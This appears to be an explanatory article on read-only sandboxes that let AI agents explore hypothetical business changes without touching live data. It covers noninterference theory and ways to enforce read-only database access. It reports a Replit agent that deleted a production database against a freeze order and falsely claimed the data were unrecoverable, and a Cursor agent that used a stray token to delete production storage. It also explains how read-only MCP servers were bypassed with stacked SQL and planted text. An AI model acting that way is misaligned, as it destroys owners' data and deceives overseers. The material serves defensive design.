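# Read-only sandboxes for AI decision support

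## What a read-only sandbox is and what it promises

A read-only sandbox is a computing environment in which a person or an AI model can use an organisation's current data to work out what would follow from a hypothetical change, without affecting the systems that run the organisation. Planners have long used spreadsheets and copied databases to answer such "what if?" questions. AI models now work on them too, by querying databases and calling business software themselves. DAPLab, a data-systems laboratory at Columbia University, reports that some models with write permission have deleted production databases. A read-only sandbox is a way to let models explore hypothetical changes without giving them that permission.

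A *live system* is one whose records or actions have real consequences, such as an order database, a mail server or a payment service. An *agent* is an AI model that works on a task by calling tools, such as database queries or email functions. *PROVISO* (2026), a paper on securing agents, describes this work as a loop in which the model proposes an action, a separate program carries it out, and the result becomes part of the history the model uses to propose its next action. Some of these actions change records or send data out, and nobody can undo them.

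Suppose a buyer has 1,200 units of a product in stock and sells 80 a day, so the stock will last 15 days. A delivery is due on day 10, when 400 units will be left. The buyer hears that the supplier is in difficulties and asks what would happen if the delivery came on day 24. The stock, the rate of sale and the due date are the *base state*, the live data the question builds on. The *scenario* is a set of assumed changes to that state, worked through to see what would follow. Here the only change is to the delivery date, from day 10 to day 24. Stock runs out at the close of day 15 and the delivery arrives at the close of day 24, which leaves 9 days with nothing to sell. At 80 a day, the shortfall is 720 units.

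That answer calls for action, so the sandbox produces a *draft*, a stored proposal for an emergency order of 720 units. No supplier has received anything and no money has moved. To *commit* the draft is to apply it to the live system, and that takes someone with separate authority, say a purchasing manager. (The word has a looser sense elsewhere. In *PROVISO*, to commit an action is just to pass it to the program that executes it.)

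*Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes most of today's data agents as read-only in the sense that they retrieve records, combine them and return an answer. An agent in a sandbox can also move the delivery date, place trial orders and look at the resulting warehouse plan. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) gives a larger example, in which an agent looking for a new crew for a delayed flight would have to try out various hypothetical transactions, each with dozens of updates to several databases, before presenting the options to a human decision maker. The agent needs to make those updates somewhere other than the airline's real roster.

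### The promise as an equation

"Nothing changes" is a poor statement of the promise, because live data change all the time. Customers go on buying while the scenario runs. The useful comparison is between two histories with the same outside events, one in which the scenario ran and one in which it did not. Write *o* for the outside events in their order (sales, deliveries, a clerk's corrections) and *s* for everything the scenario does, at whatever moments it does it. Then for every *o* and every *s*:

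live state after *o* and *s* = live state after *o* alone

If three customers buy one unit each in the meantime, the live stock figure must be 1,197 in both histories. 1,917 would break the promise because it would include the 720 units. 1,200 would also break it, because the scenario would have blocked three real sales.

Computer scientists call this property *noninterference*. Goguen and Meseguer (1982) introduced it in *Security Policies and Security Models* as a general way to write down security policies. They model a system as a machine with states, users and commands. A group of users G does not interfere with a second group G′ if removing G's commands from any sequence of commands never changes the output that any member of G′ sees, given the same starting state. For a sandbox, G is the agents running scenarios and G′ is everyone who uses the live systems. Goguen and Meseguer call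 a group that interferes with nobody outside it "invisible", because its members can see without being seen. Complete isolation is a different policy that forbids flow in both directions, so an isolated sandbox would have no live data to reason from.

The words "every *s*" cover the scenario the designers had in mind, and also those in which the agent misreads its task or follows an instruction that somebody planted in a document. The promise therefore can't rely on the model's good sense, and holds only if the surrounding system enforces it. The equation takes *o* as given, so noninterference constrains the machinery but leaves people free to act on what they have learned. If the buyer reads "720" on the screen and telephones the supplier, her call is an outside event and belongs in both histories.

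Goguen and Meseguer compare what users see, whereas the equation above compares stored states, which is stricter: a difference in a field that nobody ever reads would count as a breach. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, connects the two by grouping together all the states that look alike to a given party. He then sets out a version of the "unwinding theorem", which replaces a claim about all possible histories with three conditions on single steps:

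- States that look alike to a party give that party the same outputs.
- An action by someone who must not interfere leaves the state looking the same.
- Any action, applied to two states that look alike, leaves two states that still look alike.

The last condition is easy to overlook. Suppose a trial order takes the next number from the live order counter, which the designers did not consider part of what live users see. The stock table looks untouched after the scenario, but an ordinary event, the next real order, makes the hidden change visible because the order is numbered 5002 instead of 5001.

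### The exceptions

A literal reading of the equation rules out drafts. If *o* includes the manager's commit of the emergency order, the commit sends out an order for 720 units in the history with the scenario but does nothing in the history without it, because there is no draft to commit. The two live states then differ by 720 units on order, even though everyone did what they should.

Rushby's report deals with policies of this kind. His standard example is an encryption controller. Messages arrive on one side and leave for the network on the other, and they may cross only through the encryption device or a bypass for the address headers. The arriving side may influence the device, and the device may influence the departing side, but the arriving side must not influence the departing side directly, so permission to influence is not transitive. Rushby reports that the formula Goguen and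 Meseguer proposed for such channels in 1982 was incorrect. He credits Haigh and Young with the first satisfactory treatment, in which one looks at what happened after an action to decide whether its influence was allowed. Under the corresponding rule for the sandbox, a scenario may affect the live state only by storing a draft that an authorised person then commits. As long as *o* contains no commit of one of the scenario's drafts, the original equation should hold in full.

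The draft channel is the only way a scenario should be able to lead to a business action. The channel does not ensure that 720 is the right number or that the manager looked at it before committing. Rushby, too, treats what the mediating component has to do as a separate problem.

Reads can also change the live system, and the promise has to allow for this. When the agent reads the stock figure, the live database may add a line to its access log. The organisation wants that line because it helps people notice when an agent reads data it shouldn't. But if the log counts as part of the live state, every logged read breaks the promise. It is sensible to name the log as an exception, limit what a scenario can put in it, and make sure that no live process acts on it. If a live rule raised the reorder level of products that people often look up, for example, the scenario's reads would lead to real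 purchases. Lampson (1973) describes a similar problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. A customer wants to run someone else's program without letting it pass the customer's data to its owner, but the owner must still receive a bill, which can carry a hidden message. Lampson suggests restricting the bill's format so that it can convey only a few bits, or tens of bits.

Computing load is harder to isolate. Every query that a live machine answers takes processor time and disk access from its other work, and Liu and colleagues note that a single agent can in theory issue hundreds or thousands of requests a second. If the scenario's queries slow the order system until one of the three customers gives up, the stock figure is 1,198 instead of 1,197, and the scenario has changed the live state without writing a row. As long as the sandbox reads from a machine that also does live work, it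 can only promise to limit this effect, not eliminate it. Lampson described the same problem for secrecy, since a program can signal to an observer by varying its load on the machine. Blocking such a channel could take a lot of resources, so he suggested limiting its capacity instead, which takes fewer, for customers who can accept some leakage.

### Three promises that people confuse

The equation covers only writing. It does not promise that nothing leaks or that nobody commits anything without authority, though someone who hears that a system is "read-only" may easily assume both. These are separate promises, and Saltzer and Schroeder already had terms for them in the 1970s. The glossary in their paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* distinguishes permission to read from permission to write. It defines *confinement* as giving a borrowed program access to data while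 ensuring that the program cannot release them. It uses *prescript* for a rule that someone must follow before getting access, which leaves room for human judgment.

The stock example shows how each can fail alone.

The agent could leak data even if the order database stays unchanged and the draft waits for the manager as it should. For example, to estimate how likely the delay is, it might send the supplier's name and the stock figure to an outside forecasting service that isn't authorized to have either.

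Suppose the agent runs on the firm's own machines with no connection to the outside, but its database login allows writing, and it enters "day 24" in the live purchase table instead of in the scenario. The lorry still comes on day 10, but the warehouse now expects it on day 24, even though nothing has left the firm and nobody has committed a draft.

Or suppose the scenario writes nothing to the live tables, reveals nothing, and stores its draft correctly. A warehouse clerk with no purchasing rights then opens the list of drafts and presses "commit", and the system accepts it. The firm has ordered 720 units without authorization. Some commercial software separates the permissions for this reason. In Palantir's *Scenarios*, for instance, permission to try an action in a scenario does not include permission to apply it to the main data.

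All three promises fit the 1982 definition if one changes who must not interfere with whom. For writing, scenarios must not interfere with live users. For leaks, confidential live data must not interfere with what outsiders see. For authority, Goguen and Meseguer describe nearly the same case, a policy under which certain commands have an effect only when one designated security officer uses them. Here, the command would be "commit" and the officer would be the purchasing manager. Their method doesn't cover authentication, so the system needs another way to verify that the person pressing the button is the manager.

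Leaks are probably the hardest of the three to rule out. A stray write leaves evidence that somebody may find, such as a wrong date in a table, but Lampson pointed out that a leak generally leaves no indication. A leak can also result from steps that are each harmless on their own. Ang and colleagues describe an agent that asks for a department's total travel expenses and then for the same total without one employee. Both queries meet a rule that allows only totals, but the difference between the answers is that employee's expenses. Goguen and Meseguer treat this kind of inference as outside their approach. Private copies of the data can provide what Ang and colleagues call "state safety", but not what they call "data safety".

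Some formal work supports keeping these two promises separate. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) present a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label recording whether it is secret and whether it comes from an untrusted source. A programmer can deliberately override the trust part of a label, for example to let an agent act on a figure from a supplier's email. They prove, with a proof checker, that this override leaves the guarantee about secrets intact, and that overriding the secrecy part leaves the guarantee about trust intact. Their trust labels track influence rather than writes as such, so the theorem is related to the sandbox's promises but does not prove them. It does show that a designer can explicitly relax one guarantee without inadvertently losing the other.

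### A shadow and not a twin

Engineers who build digital copies of machines and factories classify them by the direction of data flow, and the same scheme helps to classify the sandbox. Kritzinger, Karner and colleagues (2018) used it in *Digital Twin in manufacturing* to sort the literature on "digital twins", a term that disciplines were using differently. *Towards a Unifying Reference Model for Digital Twins of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) restates the distinction with examples. A *digital model*, such as a design drawing of a car, neither receives data automatically from the real thing nor sends any back. A *digital shadow*, such as the dashboard that displays a car's speed and mileage, receives data automatically. A *digital twin* also sends data back automatically, so a change to the copy changes the original.

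A read-only sandbox resembles a digital shadow, because data flow automatically only from the live system to the copy. *Mathematical Modeling of a Cognitive Continuum Digital Shadow for Large-Scale, Cross-Facility Workflows* (2026), which models computing work spread over several facilities, uses a shadow instead of a twin because cybersecurity makes it very unlikely that a twin could control the real system. A shadow mirrors the present, however, while a sandbox scenario deliberately departs from it. In the buyer's sandbox, the stock figure follows the live one, but the delivery date is changed for the scenario.

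Drafts make the sandbox harder to classify. *Trans-Domain Digital Twin* (2026) counts recommendations as something a twin can return to the real system, and a drafted emergency order for 720 units is a recommendation. By that definition, a sandbox with a draft channel is already part of the way to being a twin. The stricter test requires the return flow to be automatic, and a draft that waits for a manager does not meet it. If the firm committed drafts automatically, data would flow automatically in both directions and the sandbox would be a twin.

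## Giving the sandbox read access without write access

The simplest way to make an agent read-only is to tell it not to write, but this can fail. Two companies gave roughly this instruction to agents that could still write, and each agent deleted a live database.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app on Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes software from a user's descriptions. Lemkin had ordered a freeze, meaning that nothing could be changed, and had repeated the order many times, including eleven warnings in capital letters. After nine days of work the agent deleted the production database (the one with the real data), which held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. It then told him, falsely, that the data could not be recovered. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered it manually.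 SaaStr has also published its own account.

SaaStr's main explanation is that the app had a single database for development and live use, so an agent working on the app could also write to the live data. Lemkin's team hadn't realised this. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and live databases and a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat. SaaStr welcomed both but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze.

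The other company, PocketOS, makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations. Its founder, Crane, described the deletion of 24 April 2026 in a post the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A coding agent, Cursor running the model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a rehearsal copy of the system. It found a mismatch in login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company, using an access token from an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could delete anything. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

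Crane wrote while the data were still missing and believed that the backups were gone too. Abdelwahab's later account from Railway's side, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reports that the company recovered everything and that the backups had only looked unavailable on screen. Crane also complains that Railway offered no narrower kind of token. Abdelwahab replies that narrower kinds existed, but concedes that the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Both agree that this token gave access to the whole account.

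Crane's agent was working under written rules, and the one it later quoted forbids destructive *git* commands (git is a tool for managing versions of code) unless the user asks for them. Read literally, that rule doesn't cover storage volumes, so even an obedient model would have had to extend it to them. A better rule would have had the same weakness, because an instruction is only part of the text that goes into the model. It affects which actions the model is likely to propose, but the program that carries out those actions doesn't check them against the instruction. In Crane's words, "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing." DAPLab cites both deletions as evidence that better models alone won't solve the problem.

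Both agents later produced apologetic explanations, one of which mentioned panic. These explanations are further output from the same models, so they are weak evidence of the cause. It is much better established that each agent could reach a live database and had the permissions needed to destroy it.

An instruction not to write probably reduces the number of attempted writes, so it is worth having. The table ranks it with seven stronger places to enforce the rule.

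| Where the rule sits | What refuses a write | Who could switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | Nothing outside the model | Anyone whose text reaches the model |
| Restricted tool list | The program that offers the tools | Whoever configures that program |
| Text filter on queries | A search for forbidden or permitted words | Whoever configures the filter |
| Query parser | A check of the query's structure | Whoever configures the parser |
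| Read-only transaction | The database, until the transaction ends | Anyone who can send a command that ends it, perhaps the agent |
| Account without write permission | The database, at every statement | A database administrator, or whoever chooses the agent's account |
| Session locked to read-only | The database, until the connection closes | Nobody within the session; whoever sets up the next one |
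| Replica or snapshot | A separate copy with no route back | Whoever can give the agent a login to the live database |

### Restricted tool lists

Many agents reach a database through a small program that offers the model a fixed set of tools. A program that follows the usual standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), is called an *MCP server*. *MCP Servers for SQL* (Vivek, 2026) points out that the model can't call a tool for deleting tables if the server doesn't define one. Cockroach Labs, a database company, has users grant read and write permission separately. An agent with read permission can list databases, inspect the structure of a table and run select queries. Write permission adds tools for creating tables and inserting rows, but the agent still can't drop or empty a table.

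A tool list controls only the tools on it. Cursor's agent at PocketOS could also send ordinary web requests, and it used the token it had found to call Railway's programming interface directly. Railway's dashboard would have held the deletion for 48 hours so that a user could undo it, but the interface carried it out at once. Railway has since added the same delay to the interface. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's MCP server, whose predefined tools supposedly make it impossible for an agent to go rogue, but that is true only if the agent has no other route to Railway, such as a token in a forgotten file.

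The other weakness is tools that are too general. A "run query" tool typically accepts any SQL, the language programs use to both read and change databases, so a list containing only this tool may permit everything. A designer can instead offer fixed queries with blanks, such as "stock of product ___". Three of these would give the buyer in the stock example her stock figure, rate of sale and due date. But an agent couldn't use them to ask questions nobody had foreseen, and being able to ask such questions is much of the reason for having a sandbox.

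Blanks need protection too. Akamai, a network security company, reviewed about 300 official MCP servers and found an unprotected blank in the one for Apache Doris, an analytics database. The blank was for a database name, and the server put whatever was entered there in front of the query without checking it. The server had a query validator, but it examined only the first part of the combined text.

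### Text filters and query parsers

If an agent can write its own SQL, the sandbox has to distinguish reads from writes. The crudest method is to search the query for keywords. The MCP server for Apache Pinot, another analytics database that Akamai examined, checked only that a query began with SELECT, the SQL word for reading. OSV's *CVE-2025-59333* describes the same check in a different server. (OSV is a database of flaws in open-source software, and CVE numbers identify publicly catalogued security flaws.) This check can miss writes because SQL allows several statements in one message, so a read can be followed by a write.

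ProxySQL, a program that passes queries from applications to databases, had a more elaborate filter and the same problem. Sawicki's *CVE-2026-48774* describes one of its tools, which was named and documented as read-only. The tool converted the whole query to capitals, rejected it if it contained a phrase on a list of dangerous ones, and otherwise accepted it if it began with a permitted word. But the tool's database connection accepted several statements at once. Sawicki sent a harmless read followed by a command that wasn't on the list, and the database renamed a table.

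ProxySQL's reply contained only the result of the read, so neither the agent nor a person checking its output would have had reason to suspect a change, although the next query failed with an error about commands being out of sync. Sawicki got the same result on the official releases 4.0.6, 4.0.7 and 4.0.8. Version 4.0.9 fixes the problem. Sawicki recommends that similar tools use connections that accept one statement at a time, parse the SQL properly, authorise every statement in it, and use a database login that can't write.

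Another weakness of lists of forbidden words is that a database often has more than one way to do the same thing. HOL's *CVE-2026-85787* explains that Amazon's MCP server for PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, blocked a command that changes settings but not a built-in function with the same effect. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) describes the general fault as an incomplete list of disallowed inputs. The developers closed the known gaps by lengthening the list, but they can't easily show that it is now complete.

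A parser does better because it works out the grammatical structure of the query. It can count statements and tell the command DELETE from a product called "Delete key", which a word filter might block. But a parser that checks only whether a query is a SELECT will accept queries that do more than read the database, because a SELECT can call functions. AI2SQL's *Your "Read-Only" Database MCP Probably Isn't* gives the example of a built-in PostgreSQL function that returns files from the server's disk. Other functions cancel another user's query or end their connection.

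A parser therefore also needs a list of permitted functions, and has to apply it wherever a function can occur. Postgres MCP Pro, an independent MCP server, had such a list for its restricted mode but did not apply it in every part of a query. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-85620* listed no fixed version of the server as of 3 December 2026. Even a complete check of names would miss writes made by stored procedures, which are programs that an organisation keeps inside the database. Some run with their creator's rights instead of the caller's. *MCP database servers' "read-only mode" is a string check* notes that such procedures escape enforcement even in a server whose parser it considers sound. The query contains only the procedure's name, so the parser never receives the code that does the writing.

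The parser and the database must also interpret the text the same way. They did not in pgAdmin, a PostgreSQL management tool whose AI assistant runs queries written by a model. In June 2026, NVD's *CVE-2026-12045 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, described how a person who could plant text in a table might get the model to send several statements at once, including some that changed data. The developers added a parser that accepted only a single statement beginning with one of six permitted words.

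About six weeks later, OSV's *CVE-2026-17351* (2026) reported that this had failed. The parser and PostgreSQL used different rules for where quoted text ends, so the parser could count one statement where PostgreSQL ran four. A proposed second repair would have set the database driver, the code that talks to PostgreSQL, to a mode that permits only single statements. Under pgAdmin's default settings, this had no effect and raised no error. The repair that worked changes the setting on the assistant's own connection so that PostgreSQL rejects any message with more than one statement. The limit on the number of statements then no longer depends on a separate parser reading the text the same way PostgreSQL does.

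### Read-only transactions

Extra statements were so dangerous in pgAdmin because its protection rested on a read-only transaction, which an extra statement could end. A transaction is a group of statements that the database treats as a unit, and it ends with a command to keep or discard the changes. If a program opens the transaction as read-only, PostgreSQL refuses to change the data until it ends. This blocks writes that a check of the first word would let through. NVD mentions queries that begin as a read but contain a write, and a diagnostic command that times a write by performing it.

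The command that ends a transaction is itself just a line of SQL. If the agent can send it, the protection stops there.

The reference MCP server for PostgreSQL that Anthropic published in November 2024 was meant to give read-only access, but a query could gain write access. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) explains how. For each query, the server took a connection from a shared pool, opened a read-only transaction, ran the text it had received, rolled back any changes and returned the connection. PostgreSQL refused a plain request to delete all the tables. But the driver accepted several statements in one text, so a query could end the read-only transaction and then run more statements with full write access. The server's final rollback could not undo those changes because the transaction had already ended. Datadog's demonstration left the database empty.

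Datadog classes this as SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which outside text runs as commands that the designers did not mean to allow. The usual remedy is to stop outsiders from supplying whole commands, but this tool was meant to run whatever query the agent wrote. The fix uses prepared statements, which limit PostgreSQL to one statement per message, and closes the connection after each call. pgAdmin later adopted prepared statements for the same purpose.

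A researcher reported the flaw eight days after the first release. Datadog found it independently and reported it in April 2025, along with a patch. The software company Zed Industries fixed its own copy and released it the day it received the patch. Anthropic fixed the source code on 29 May 2025 and archived the project the same day, but it did not update the packages that people download. In August 2025 Datadog counted 21,000 weekly downloads of the unfixed package from npm, a public library of JavaScript code, and another 1,000 of a ready-to-run version. These counts don't show how many people use the package, because automated systems download it repeatedly, but archiving a project evidently does little to remove it from the systems that depend on it.

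Vivek reports that in July 2026 an independent penetration tester named Maximilian Hildebrand published ways around the read-only restriction in 14 MCP servers for SQL databases, including the official one for MariaDB. Some servers had incomplete lists of forbidden words. Others let additional statements through or pasted a tool's arguments straight into the query. In at least one PostgreSQL case, the fault let an attacker run code on the database's host machine.

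This account is second-hand. Vivek founded a company that sells a hosted alternative, and he dates Datadog's study to April 2026 although it appeared in August 2025, so his details deserve some caution. He also doesn't say how many servers Hildebrand tested, so the 14 can't be turned into a rate. The kinds of fault are easy to believe, though, since Amazon's server had a list with gaps, ProxySQL let extra statements through, and the Doris server pasted an argument into its query.

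### Accounts without write permission

All of these checks either examine a query before it runs or rely on a read-only state that the query can end. But a database checks an account's permissions each time it executes a statement. If the sandbox's account has only SELECT permission on the stock and purchasing tables, PostgreSQL will reject an update to either one, even if the update follows a harmless read or runs outside a read-only transaction.

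AWS's bulletin on the incomplete list calls such an account the strongest control for this reason, and recommends granting it only permission to connect and to read the parts of the database that the agent needs. AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026), a bulletin from the following week, reports that a query could get past the same server's default read-only mode and run operating system commands on the database's machine. The text check failed in every installation of the old version, but a query could run these commands only where the account was a superuser, which PostgreSQL exempts from permission checks, or had explicit permission to run programs.

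Supabase, which hosts PostgreSQL databases, has a read-only mode in which its MCP server runs the agent's SQL as a PostgreSQL user that can't write. The server also disables other tools that make changes, such as those for pausing a project or merging a branch, because database permissions wouldn't cover them. However, the mode depends on a setting in the web address that the agent's software uses to connect. Supabase recommends the setting, but anyone who can edit the address can remove it. On a developer's laptop, that might include the agent, if the address is in a file it is allowed to edit.

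A restricted account can still cause some side effects. By default PostgreSQL lets every account call a newly created function, so an account that can't write directly may be able to write through a function that runs with its owner's rights. An administrator has to find such functions and withdraw the default permission to call them.

Shared connections cause a less obvious problem, which Datadog demonstrated on the Anthropic server. An account with no write permission can still change the settings of its own session. Datadog's example lowered the time limit for queries to one millisecond. The server then returned the connection to the pool, and for a while, other users who received it could not run longer queries. Nobody had written a row, but one user's query had changed what another user saw, which violates noninterference if the other user is doing live work. Closing the connection after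 each call prevents this, as does keeping a separate pool for scenarios.

### Sessions locked to read-only

Google's hosted database service, Cloud SQL, has a stricter read-only mode that Google recommends for MCP tools, among other uses. Google Cloud's *Create Cloud SQL for PostgreSQL read-only sessions* calls it more robust than PostgreSQL's standard read-only options. PostgreSQL's own mode applies to a transaction. An administrator can make it the default for an account, as Vivek advises, but a session can override that default. Google's mode applies to the whole session and works at a lower level.

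When a PostgreSQL transaction first changes something, it receives a number, its *transaction ID*, which the database stores with each row the transaction creates or alters. In a read-only Cloud SQL session, the database issues no new transaction IDs, so a statement can't insert or change a row, or create or drop a table. Because all ordinary writes need a transaction ID, including those inside a stored procedure, Google doesn't have to recognise every SQL phrase that might lead to a write.

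The one exception is a transaction that has begun writing when someone switches the mode on. It already has its ID and can keep changing data until it ends. The sandbox should therefore set the mode as it connects, before the agent can send anything.

Some side effects need no transaction ID, so Google blocks these separately:

- Commands such as VACUUM, which clears out obsolete rows, and NOTIFY, which sends a message to other programs connected to the database.
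- Built-in functions, and functions written in the language C, that PostgreSQL marks as "volatile", meaning that they may have side effects. Google names one that promotes a standby server to main server, one that cancels another session's query and one that ends another session.
- Foreign data wrappers, which let a query reach into other databases.
- Functions and procedures that users have written in the database's procedural languages.

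The list matters for a sandbox because NOTIFY can cause real work without altering any table. For example, a warehouse program might print new picking lists when it receives a message that a delivery date has changed. A scenario that sent this message would make the program print them.

Blocking every volatile function would also disable many harmless ones, so Google provides an allowlist. An administrator can attach a label to a single function that allows or denies it. An optional extension called google_read_only_session labels a group of functions that Google considers safe because they don't affect global state. The group includes the handlers for two procedural languages, which presumably lets functions written in those languages run again, though they still can't obtain a transaction ID. After adding other extensions to the database, the administrator has to remove and recreate google_read_only_session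 for the labels to cover the new functions. This step is easy to forget, but the new functions then stay blocked, which is safer than allowing them by mistake.

The mode has three settings. "Off" is the default. "On" makes the session read-only, but anyone who can send commands in that session can turn it off, so it prevents accidental writes but not deliberate ones by an agent. "Locked" makes the session read-only until it ends. The sandbox can include the locked setting in its connection details. If it does, connecting to an older version of Cloud SQL that lacks the feature fails instead of silently allowing writes. An administrator can also make all of a database user's future sessions start locked.

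The lock on a user is the better choice for an agent. Connection details are only as safe as the place they are stored, and a lock on one session doesn't restrict a second session under another login. PocketOS's agent got access by finding a credential that nobody meant it to use.

A locked session and a restricted account do different jobs, so the ranking between them is only approximate. Only the account limits which tables an agent may read, and the buyer's agent shouldn't see the payroll. The lock covers procedures and functions with side effects that the account may still be able to call. It makes sense to use both where both are available. A parser in front of them is still useful for rejecting bad queries early with a clear error message, since a mistake in it no longer exposes the data.

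### What reading still affects

Even a read-only session takes processor time from the live system. To limit the load, Vivek suggests capping how long queries run, how many rows they return and how many each customer may send. The time limit needs care, because this setting was changed from inside a session in Datadog's example.

Locks are harder to notice. In PostgreSQL, even a plain read takes a light lock on the table and holds it until the transaction ends. This lock doesn't stop anyone from recording a sale, but an administrator who wants to add a column to the table has to wait for it to be released, and later queries queue behind the administrator's request. Suppose the buyer's agent opens a transaction, reads the stock table and leaves the transaction open for ten minutes while the model works on its next step. If the administrator requests the change one minute in, the order system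 can't use the stock table for the other nine. PostgreSQL can disconnect sessions that sit idle inside a transaction, and a sandbox should enable this with a short time limit.

A long transaction stops the database from removing old versions of rows that the transaction might still need, so busy tables grow and become slower to query. Queries may also add to the logs, and if a log is on the same disk as the data, an agent that sends enough long queries can fill that disk.

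### Replicas and snapshots

A *replica* is a second database server that receives a continuous stream of changes from the live one. Scenarios that read from the replica use its processor and lock its copy of the tables. PostgreSQL's standard kind of replica also refuses all writes to its data, even from a superuser. *laravel-mcp-safe-sql*, a package by afiqsazlan that lets AI tools query a web application's database, points to a replica in its sample configuration.

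A read-only replica still leaves some risks. An account with too many rights could promote the replica, which would then stop following the live database and start accepting writes. A query that can reach other machines could send data out or act on another system. The separation also depends on the agent having no login for the live database.

The drawback of a replica is that its data is always slightly out of date. The delay is often under a second, but it grows when the live database is very busy or the network is slow. Long queries can increase it too. When the live database clears out old rows, the replica has to do the same, even if a scenario is still reading them. PostgreSQL can then cancel the scenario's query or hold back the incoming changes, which makes the replica staler for everyone. A third option is to configure the replica so that the live database keeps old rows for longer.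 This spares the query and keeps the replica current, but it lets a scenario affect the live system, which the replica was meant to prevent.

A *snapshot* is a copy of the data at one moment. Its figures stay fixed while the agent works, so two scenarios that start from the same snapshot are directly comparable, but the figures become more out of date with time. In the stock example, suppose a snapshot that is one day old shows 1,280 units where the live system has 1,200. An agent that treats the snapshot as current will calculate that the stock lasts 16 days instead of 15. With the delivery on day 24, it will plan for a gap of 8 days instead of 9 and draft an order for 640 units when the firm needs 720. A replica 30 seconds behind would usually be off by no more than about one unit, which hardly matters for a warehouse but could matter a great deal for the last seat on a flight.

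The sandbox should therefore record the time of the data alongside each answer. With a timestamp showing that its figure was a day old, the agent in this example could have subtracted a day's sales before it started.

Separating the sandbox from the live database does not by itself give it current data. According to Replit's documentation, Replit now runs development databases on its own infrastructure and production databases on infrastructure run by another company, Neon. That protects live data from an agent working on the software, and such an agent may need only invented customers. The buyer's question is about real stock, so her sandbox needs a copy that stays up to date with the live system. It also needs somewhere to store "day 24", since neither a replica nor a locked session will accept the change.

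## Keeping a scenario's changes apart from live data

The usual place to store "day 24" is an *overlay*, a private layer that holds only the scenario's changes. The basic method has three rules:

- To read a record, look in the overlay first. Return the overlay's value if there is one and the base value otherwise.
- To write a record, put the new value in the overlay and leave the base state alone.
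- To end the scenario, discard the overlay.

A program between the agent and the data applies these rules. The program, but not the agent, needs two accounts: one that can read the live tables and one that can write to the overlay's storage, which should preferably be on a different server.

The table traces the delayed delivery record by record. The live order counter stands at 5001, the number that the next order will receive.

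| What the agent does | What the program does | Overlay afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the stock | Finds nothing in the overlay, returns 1,200 from the base | Empty |
| Reads the rate of sale | Returns 80 a day from the base | Empty |
| Moves the delivery to day 24 | Writes the new date to the overlay | Delivery: day 24 |
| Reads the delivery date | Returns day 24 from the overlay | Delivery: day 24 |
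| Places a trial order for 720 units | Reads 5001 from the base counter, then writes the order and the next number to the overlay | Delivery: day 24; order 5001: 720 units; counter: 5002 |
| Ends the scenario | Discards the overlay | None |

Throughout the scenario, the live tables show a delivery on day 10, a counter at 5001 and no trial order. The next real order will still be number 5001, so the scenario has not made the hidden change to the counter described earlier. If three customers each buy a unit in the meantime, the agent's next read of the stock returns 1,197.

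The numbering can still cause errors within the scenario itself. If a colleague places a real order while the scenario is running, that order also becomes number 5001, and the overlay's order 5001 hides it from the agent. A sandbox can avoid this by numbering trial records from a range that the live system never uses.

When a scenario deletes a record, the overlay must store a marker, often called a *tombstone*, so that the program treats the record as absent. Suppose the agent tests a scenario in which the supplier cancels the delivery. If the program merely removed the delivery from the overlay, the next read would fall through to the base state and find it there, due on day 10.

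Searches are harder than lookups. If the agent asks for all deliveries due after day 20, the live database won't return this delivery, because its live date is day 10. The program has to combine the two layers before it searches, adds up totals or joins tables. *Chronos* (Zhou, Mohoney and colleagues, 2026) automates this for several kinds of database by rewriting each query so that every table in it contains only the versions of records that apply in the scenario. The database then runs the query as usual.

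### Why the cost follows the number of changes

Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, define this kind of overlay formally. Their system, Sentinel, checks an agent's proposed action against company policy before the action runs. It represents the company as a graph *G*, whose nodes are people, documents, projects and groups. It translates the proposed action into a set *M* of changes to the graph and calculates

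*G′* = Apply(Fork(*G*), *M*)

Fork creates an empty overlay on *G*. Apply records each change from *M* in the overlay as an added node, an added connection or a removed node. *G′* is *G* seen through the overlay, and *G* itself never changes. In one example, an agent is about to share an onboarding folder of three files with a colleague. *M* contains three new connections, one from each file to the colleague. One of the files is restricted to HR staff and managers, so Sentinel finds a forbidden connection in *G′* and blocks the action.

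Wu and Gong prove that the time this takes grows with the number of changes in *M* and does not depend on the size of *G*. Fork takes constant time because it copies nothing. Apply takes one step per change. Sentinel then checks seven rules, each of which involves only the changes or the people they affect. When a rule needs a fact that isn't in the overlay, such as the colleague's role, Sentinel fetches just that fact from *G* in constant time. By the same reasoning, the buyer's scenario needs three overlay entries however many products her firm sells.

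Their measured times were under a millisecond, but only on graphs of about 100 nodes, so the claim about large graphs depends on the proof. The proof assumes that rules read only what changed. But if the agent asks which of the firm's orders will be late, the system has to read every order, with or without an overlay.

In *Git4Data*, Gou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a version-control layer that they built for their own database, MatrixOne. When they increased the data tenfold, two workloads that made small changes took about three times as long. A third, which scanned and rewrote a whole table, took 13.5 times as long.

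### Branches and copies

Some databases offer *branches*, which do the same job as overlays but within the database or its storage. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) defines a branch as a named, isolated state of a database that can change independently of its parent and shares as much unchanged data with it as possible. Branches share data through *copy-on-write*, in which a branch begins with references to its parent's data and the system copies a piece only when somebody changes it. An overlay is a simple form of copy-on-write. A branch usually covers the whole database, including its table structure, and normally starts from the parent's state at one moment.

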